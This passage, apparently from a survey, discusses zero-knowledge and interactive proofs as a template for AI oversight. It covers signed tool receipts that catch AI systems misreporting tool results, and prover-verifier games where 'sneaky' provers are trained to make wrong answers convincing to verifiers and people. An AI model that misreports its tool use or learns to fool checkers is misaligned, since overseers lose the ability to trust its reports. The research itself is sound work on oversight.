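Few claims are obviously this robust. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could help, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but less well against a prover that chooses where to lie. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 1,000 of its clauses are, and three lawyers judge each clause. If one clause is bad, the prover can hide it by falsifying just two of the 3,000 verdicts, or 0.07%. The verifier would have to check about 2,700 verdicts at random to have a 99% chance of finding at least one of the false ones. Asking one lawyer about every clause would take only 1,000 questions. Chen and colleagues leave open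 which realistic tasks are robust enough for their method.

They also consider oracles that are polynomials of low degree, where the verifier can check all the answers by asking the oracle a single question. Take an oracle that squares numbers modulo 17, and a program that asks it about 2 and then about 5. The prover commits to a polynomial for the questions, $G(i) = 3i - 1$, and another for the answers, $F(i) = 9i^2 - 6i + 1$. The verifier picks a random point, say 4, where $G$ is 11 and $F$ is 2, and asks the oracle for the square of 11. The answer is 121, which equals 2 modulo 17 and so matches $F$. If $F$ contained a false answer, it would agree with the correct polynomial at no more than two of the 17 points.

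Any database can be converted into a low-degree polynomial, so the method might work for claims about a fixed copy of the web. But evaluating the polynomial at a random point generally requires reading the entire database, so the verifier needs someone trustworthy to do that. Nobody knows how to convert a physician's judgement into a low-degree polynomial.

### A secret that the verifier has to read

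None of these methods keeps the witness secret. Chiesa and colleagues therefore no longer require the check to be short, reasoning that an employer might accept a slow one if it protects the medical records. They prove that even then, some oracle-aided computations have no zero-knowledge argument.

The proof uses a table of random bits with $m$ columns and $2^m$ rows, and each row has an $m$-bit label. Anyone can ask the oracle for an entry by giving its row label and column number. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros, and the witness is that row's label.

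With $m = 10$, the table has 1,024 rows, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being all zeros. The probability that no row is all zeros is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1024}\right)^{1024} \approx 0.37.$$

A verifier could read all of this small table. With $m = 100$, however, even someone who read a trillion rows would almost certainly not find an all-zero row. Someone who had the right label could check that row by reading only 100 entries.

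Suppose a protocol for this claim is complete and sound, and the table has no all-zero row. A cheating prover picks a row at random, say 0110100111, and changes only that row to all zeros in its own copy of the table. It then runs the honest prover's program on the copy, while the verifier reads the real table.

The claim is false, so the verifier has to reject it, but if the doctored table were the real one, the claim would be true and the verifier would have to accept. The prover's messages are the same in both cases, and the tables differ only in row 0110100111. The verifier can therefore decide correctly in both cases only by reading that row, which requires knowing the label.

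When the claim is true and both parties are honest, the verifier must therefore ask about the secret row. It can then check which of the rows it asked about is all zeros. This gives it the whole witness, which it could not have found alone, so the protocol is not even witness hiding.

Allowing some errors does not change this much. Chiesa and colleagues show that the probabilities of rejecting a true claim, accepting a false one and revealing a witness, averaged over random tables, must add up to at least about 37%. If the first two are 1% each, the third is at least about 35%. The bound covers only tables with exactly one all-zero row. These make up about 37% of all tables, so the witness leaks about 95% of the time in them.

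Barbara and colleagues had already used the same table to prove that the prover's messages cannot be much shorter than the witness, even if the verifier may ask many questions. Messages totalling 20 bits can take only about a million forms. If the verifier asks 1,000 questions, then for any given coin tosses it can reach at most about a billion entries across all possible messages. With $m = 100$, the all-zero row almost certainly contains none of those entries.

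In the drug example, each row stands for a molecule and each column for a test, and an entry is zero if the molecule passes. A partner who asks for a test must name the molecule. Real test results are not independent random bits, since similar molecules often behave alike. The theorem therefore rules out a method that works for every oracle, but a special method for a particular kind of test could still exist. The theorem also assumes that whoever asks a question knows what it is. The warhead inspector avoided this difficulty by measuring an object without seeing what was inside.

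#### Why debate does not help

A second prover makes short checks possible but does not keep the witness secret. If both provers receive the witness, a dishonest one can send it to the verifier. In the version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a prover announces the witness at the start anyway.

If only the first debater has the witness, the witness must stay hidden from the second debater and the verifier together, since they may cooperate. One program could play both of their parts. It would be the verifier in a protocol with a single prover and would learn exactly what the two of them learn, so the theorem about the table applies to it. This argument requires the second debater to run in polynomial time, so it does not cover debates in which the honest opponent needs longer, but such debates would be of little practical use.

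Random checks on a robust computation have a similar problem, because the verifier sees the questions it checks. A single question about whether a particular molecule binds to its target reveals the whole molecule.

### Signed answers

The verifier has to read the secret row only because it cannot otherwise tell whether the prover's answers are genuine. Chiesa and colleagues solve this by having the oracle sign its answers. For a question $q$ with answer $a$, the oracle returns $a$ and a digital signature on the pair $(q, a)$. Anyone with the public verification key can check the signature without asking the oracle again.

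1. The prover runs the program $D$ on its secret data and collects a signed answer to each question.
2. It keeps the data, questions, answers and signatures to itself.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that it knows secret data and a list of signed answers for which every signature is valid and the program accepts.

The statement in step 3 is an ordinary NP statement because someone with the list could check it without consulting the physician or the laboratory. The usual methods therefore work, and the proof can be short. If the claim were false, an extractor could recover the list by rewinding the prover, and the list would have to contain a false answer with a valid signature, which means the prover would have forged a signature. The protocol is secure if nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash.

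In the version that Chiesa and colleagues analyse, a cheating prover might pass one run with probability up to about 3/4, so the parties repeat it. The probability of passing all of 128 runs is at most about 1 in $10^{16}$. Chiesa and colleagues suggest a modern hash-based argument for practical use.

The employer now has to trust the physician, or whoever else holds the signing key. The signer must sign only genuine answers, keep the key safe, and keep the questions private, since they may contain the patient's data. Anyone who steals the key can prove false claims, as can anyone who keeps the secret from a setup ceremony. A laboratory could sign its own test results, and a secure chip could sign the answers of a database or an AI model.

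The theorem treats the oracle as a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question, and a human signer is supposed to reuse the old signature when a question comes up again. But a prover that gets an unfavourable answer from a physician could rephrase the question or ask another physician, and include only the favourable reply in its list. To prevent this, the program has to specify the wording of the questions and who answers them. It also has to ensure that the records belong to the right employee, for example by accepting only records that the hospital has signed.

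*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a simpler use of signatures. AI systems that call tools, such as an email search, sometimes misreport the results. In Basu's system, the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call with a key that the model does not have. Unlike zero-knowledge proofs, the receipts hide nothing from the checker. If the search found three emails and the model reports five, comparing the report with the receipt exposes the mistake. The system caught 94.2% of references to calls that never happened and 87.6% of misstated counts, adding less than 15 milliseconds per response. These figures come from Basu's own set of 1,800 test cases, 1,200 with planted errors, so they may not carry over to the errors that models make in ordinary use.

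### Should AI oversight follow this template?

Zero-knowledge proofs are attractive as a template for AI oversight mainly because the verifier does not have to trust the prover or match its abilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a program that plays Go better than any human. No human could have told it which moves to make, but it could learn by playing against itself because it is easy to check who has won. If people could check an AI system's other claims as easily, it would matter less that the system is more capable than they are.

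Many important claims have no formal relation to check. Nobody has written a program that decides whether an economic plan is fair or a new AI system is safe to release. Oracle-aided computation partly addresses this problem, because the program can leave the difficult judgements to people. But someone still has to decide which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, and if the experts share a mistaken belief, the protocol will confirm it. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case in which the verifier has no description of the computation, as when people train an AI system to do something they do not know how to do themselves.

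Even where there is a relation to check, it may be the wrong one. As Basu points out, a proof of inference is just as valid when the model's answer is false. The remedy is to prove a different claim. "The laboratory signed test results that support this conclusion" says more about a drug than "this model wrote this report". The evidence is then only as good as the laboratory's work, but that is also true of conclusions that people reach without any AI. (Basu's other complaint, that proofs take minutes per query, has lost some of its force since FlashProve.)

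The objection specific to zero knowledge is that it withholds information that people who oversee AI systems usually want. If a system has written a program and claims that it contains no back door, the system's developer would rather read the program than receive a proof that reveals only that the claim is true. A reader may notice a problem that nobody thought to include in the claim. Hiding the witness also makes errors harder to find afterwards, as users of Zcash's Orchard pool discovered. There is little reason to allow secrecy when only the AI system would benefit from it.

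Often, however, the secret belongs to someone else. The medical records belong to the employee and the molecule to the drug company, while the verifier is an employer or business partner with no right to either. Chiesa and colleagues list cases where private data given to AI services was exposed. DeepSeek left a database of over a million log entries open to anyone, with no password, and data brokers reportedly sold chatbot transcripts that included patient information healthcare workers had typed in. Verification didn't cause these leaks, but every organisation that receives data to check a claim is another place it can leak from. But a zero-knowledge proof can't hide what the claim itself reveals. An employee who can't produce a proof of fitness, for example, has disclosed something about their health.

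Dangerous knowledge, such as Google's secret quantum circuits, is the other case where secrecy may be worthwhile. If an AI system found an attack of that kind, its developer's own safety staff could still see everything even if the public could not. But if the claim depends on an expert's judgement, the expert who signs the answers has to see the dangerous details too.

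## Experiments with trained provers and verifiers

In the protocols for outside judgement, people answer the difficult questions, but someone still has to specify what the verifier does. Researchers have also trained neural networks to act as the prover, the verifier or both. No theorem then guarantees that training will produce a prover that can convince the verifier. If the verifier is also trained, there is usually no guarantee that it will reject false claims.

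### A trained prover and a fixed verifier

The safest arrangement is to train only the prover. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a model self-proving if it gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier is a hand-written program that has been proved sound. A badly trained model may fail to prove its correct answers, but no training can make it reliably get false answers accepted, even if it has access to the verifier's code.

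The test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 30 and 42 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair 3 and −2, because $3 \times 30 - 2 \times 42 = 6$. The verifier can check that this equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. A model that answers 3 fails because every sum of whole-number multiples of 30 and 42 is a multiple of 6, and one that answers 12 fails because 12 does not divide 30.

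Amit and colleagues trained a small language model with 6.3 million weights in several ways. In the simplest, the model imitated proofs that the verifier accepts. They then added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own proofs and training strengthens whatever led to the accepted ones. In a third version, the model imitated proofs that included some intermediate steps. They tested the models on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

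| Training | Correct answer | Correct answer and accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Imitating proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Imitating proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The last column measures completeness, averaged over questions. The first self-proving model answered almost all the questions correctly but failed to prove nearly 40% of its correct answers. Reinforcement learning helped, but it took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for imitation. How much it helped is uncertain because the paper gives starting points between 40% and 60%. The experiments did not involve secrecy, since anyone can compute these proofs quickly.

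Present methods require a separate verifier and trained model for each task. The reinforcement-learning part has nevertheless spread widely as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR does not automatically provide the guarantee, because a developer can use any checker to supply the rewards, including an unsound one.

### Training the verifier too

For many tasks, such as judging a solution written in ordinary language, nobody has a sound checker. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed training both the prover and the verifier. The verifier tries to find the right answer to a yes-or-no question, while the prover tries to convince it of a particular answer, right or wrong. They proved that the game has dysfunctional solutions if the prover commits to its strategy first. The verifier should commit first,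 so that provers can look for weaknesses in its rule. This matches the definition of soundness, which fixes the verifier and allows any prover.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems, in rounds of two stages each.

1. A small verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct, using problems with known answers.
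2. A much larger prover learned two roles by reinforcement learning. In the helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong ones that did.

The next verifier then trained on a mixture that included the new solutions.

The team also asked people to judge solutions in 45 seconds each. When the team trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became hard to follow and people judged them less accurately. According to the news report *OpenAI Trains AI to Explain Itself Better*, people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions. Over the rounds of the game, by contrast, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. They also got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, which suggests that the game taught the model to deceive as well as to explain. However,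 the result for the sneaky prover comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

To test soundness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against the verifiers, using three reward schemes. Verifiers a hundredth the size of the prover resisted all three attacks after the initial round, at least for the 8,000 training steps allowed. Verifiers a thousandth the size remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fourth round. These results show soundness only against trained attackers, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover, even within one family of models.

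Training for clear solutions also lowered accuracy, an effect called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee avoid the tax by training one model to solve problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solutions so that a small verifier can check them. The translator must keep the solver's answer, but it loses reward for making a wrong answer look convincing.

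Kim and Lee used Llama 2 with 7 billion weights for the solver and translator, and got 56.9% of 1,024 test problems right, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. Their version of the older method got 22.3%. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, since the older method's prover could not reason before writing its proof, which they think could be another main cause of the gap. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. Their evidence on soundness is that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

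### One message or a conversation

In the games above, the verifier reads one message and decides. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let the verifier ask questions. They compared the single-message game with debate, with a conversation between the verifier and one prover, and with a conversation involving two provers who cannot talk to each other. They proved that for the one-prover conversation, the game's solutions correspond to valid interactive proofs. This result requires the players to minimise their worst error over all inputs, but the experiments used ordinary training, which mainly reduces average error.

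Their first task was to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic. The data consisted of 10,000 graphs with about ten points each, and the verifier was a neural network too limited to solve the task reliably by itself. Only the one-prover conversation did better than the verifier alone. In that conversation, the verifier could name a point in one graph and see whether the prover found a matching point in the other. It could not do this in the single-message game, and Hammond and Adam-Day think it is harder to learn with two provers.

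In the second task, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program did what its description required. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o served as the provers and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Both models learned over eight rounds from conversations with good outcomes. All the protocols did better than a verifier trained alone, and the two conversational protocols did best, improving accuracy by about 11%.

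However, a different training method, which sometimes replaced the verifier's guess with the true answer, also made the lone verifier much more accurate. Part of the original improvement may therefore reflect poor training of the lone verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test ten times and counted the programs that the verifier judged wrongly every time, a number that most protocols reduced. This count indicates soundness better than average accuracy does, but it covers only the provers they trained.

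### A trained simulator

Hammond and Adam-Day also turned the definition of zero knowledge into a training signal. Their zero-knowledge version adds two networks to the one-prover conversation. A second verifier is trained to draw out messages from the prover that nobody could have predicted. A simulator receives the problem and its correct answer, and is trained to produce the same conversations without the prover. The prover gets a higher reward when the simulator succeeds, so it learns to convince the first verifier using only messages the simulator could have produced.

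They proved that an ideal solution of this game would be a zero-knowledge proof. They report secrecy measurements only for the graph task, where the difference between real and simulated conversations tended to shrink as they gave secrecy more weight in the prover's reward. This shows that training can reduce leakage, but not that the result is zero knowledge, because the definition requires a simulator for every verifier and the experiment trained one verifier at a time. The measured leakage was too low if that verifier was bad at extracting secrets, and too high if the simulator was badly trained. The published measure is also an average, so it could hide a few problems on which the prover revealed everything.

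### People as verifiers

A person who follows a sound procedure can still make mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, include these mistakes in the theory. A person questions a language model about a fixed claim and carries out a series of checks. One failed check means rejection. Suppose a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most $q$, and the person performs it correctly with probability at least $c$. A false claim then passes with probability at most

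$$1 - c(1 - q).$$

If a random test of a matrix multiplication exposes an error at least half the time, and a person performs the test correctly 99% of the time, a false claim passes one check with probability at most 50.5% and five checks with probability at most 3.3%. If the model also gives an adequate response 99% of the time, a true claim passes all five with probability at least 90%. Four checks would let a false claim through up to 6.5% of the time. Six would lower the guarantee for a true claim to 89%, so a longer review is not always better.

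Some reviews cannot reliably both reject faulty work and accept correct work. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements, where the organiser checks one at random each time and is right 90% of the time. Reducing the risk of accepting a faulty schedule to 5% takes 332 passed checks, and a correct schedule has almost no chance of passing them all.

The theorem allows mistakes in different rounds to be correlated, but the value of $c$ must hold after any conversation and against any prover, including one that gives accurate information in a confusing way. An average success rate from a user study would not establish this. Zhang and colleagues have not yet run such a study, and they assume the human error rates in their examples.

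Their experiments used language models as both prover and verifier. The prover answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, or 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. The verifier could challenge each answer before deciding. The table shows the share of initial answers that the verifier accepted without the prover changing them.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
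|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 4.4% | 54.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 73.5% |

On the harder test, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so its approval was worthless as evidence.

In a further test on GPQA Diamond, Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted it in 6.1% of cases, and in 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence. The difference could be chance. Sonnet followed fixed instructions and had no training in fooling Haiku, and Haiku did not carry out the checks that the theorem requires, so neither figure is a soundness error.

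Stopping early could leak information, because the moment when the verifier stops depends on the prover's answers. Zhang and colleagues also prove that stopping early does not harm secrecy if a simulator can reproduce the full conversation, including what would have followed, and if the stopping point can be computed efficiently from what the verifier sees. One can then simulate the full conversation and cut it off where the verifier would have stopped. The proof covers only an honest verifier. Nobody has built such a simulator for free conversation with a language model, whose mistakes might depend on private data. In the schedule and matrix examples, the honest prover has nothing to hide, because the verifier could compute the same answers itself.

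### When no attack succeeds

If a trained attacker fails to fool a verifier in 1,000 attempts, one can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than about 0.3% of the time on similar questions. This bound does not apply to a different attacker, or to the same one after more training, whereas soundness covers even attackers that nobody has thought of.

Repetition is also less useful with a trained verifier. In the graph isomorphism protocol, the verifier tosses a new coin each round, so every round is another chance to catch a cheating prover. But a neural network that has learned to accept a certain kind of bad argument may accept it every time.

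A trained verifier can be proved sound under strong assumptions. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) starts with a finite list of possible verifiers, one of which is exactly right. The method discards those that disagree with the training examples and accepts a proof only if all the rest accept it. The correct verifier always stays on the list, so the method never accepts a faulty proof. But the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the length of the list. A network with a million 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and possibly none of them is exactly right.

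Without a theorem, a stronger test would freeze the verifier and train new attackers against it, using several different rewards and much more computing power than the original provers had. Kirchner and colleagues also recommend attacks that use the verifier's internal workings. The results should show how the attackers' success grows with computing power and on which questions the verifier does worst. It would also help to plant known weaknesses in a copy of the verifier and count how many the attackers find, as BEAK was tested on known bugs in zkVMs.

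Such tests involve training models to mislead. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that this could also produce models that manipulate people. The pilot study at OpenAI, despite its flaws, suggests that tricks learned against a small verifier can work on people too.
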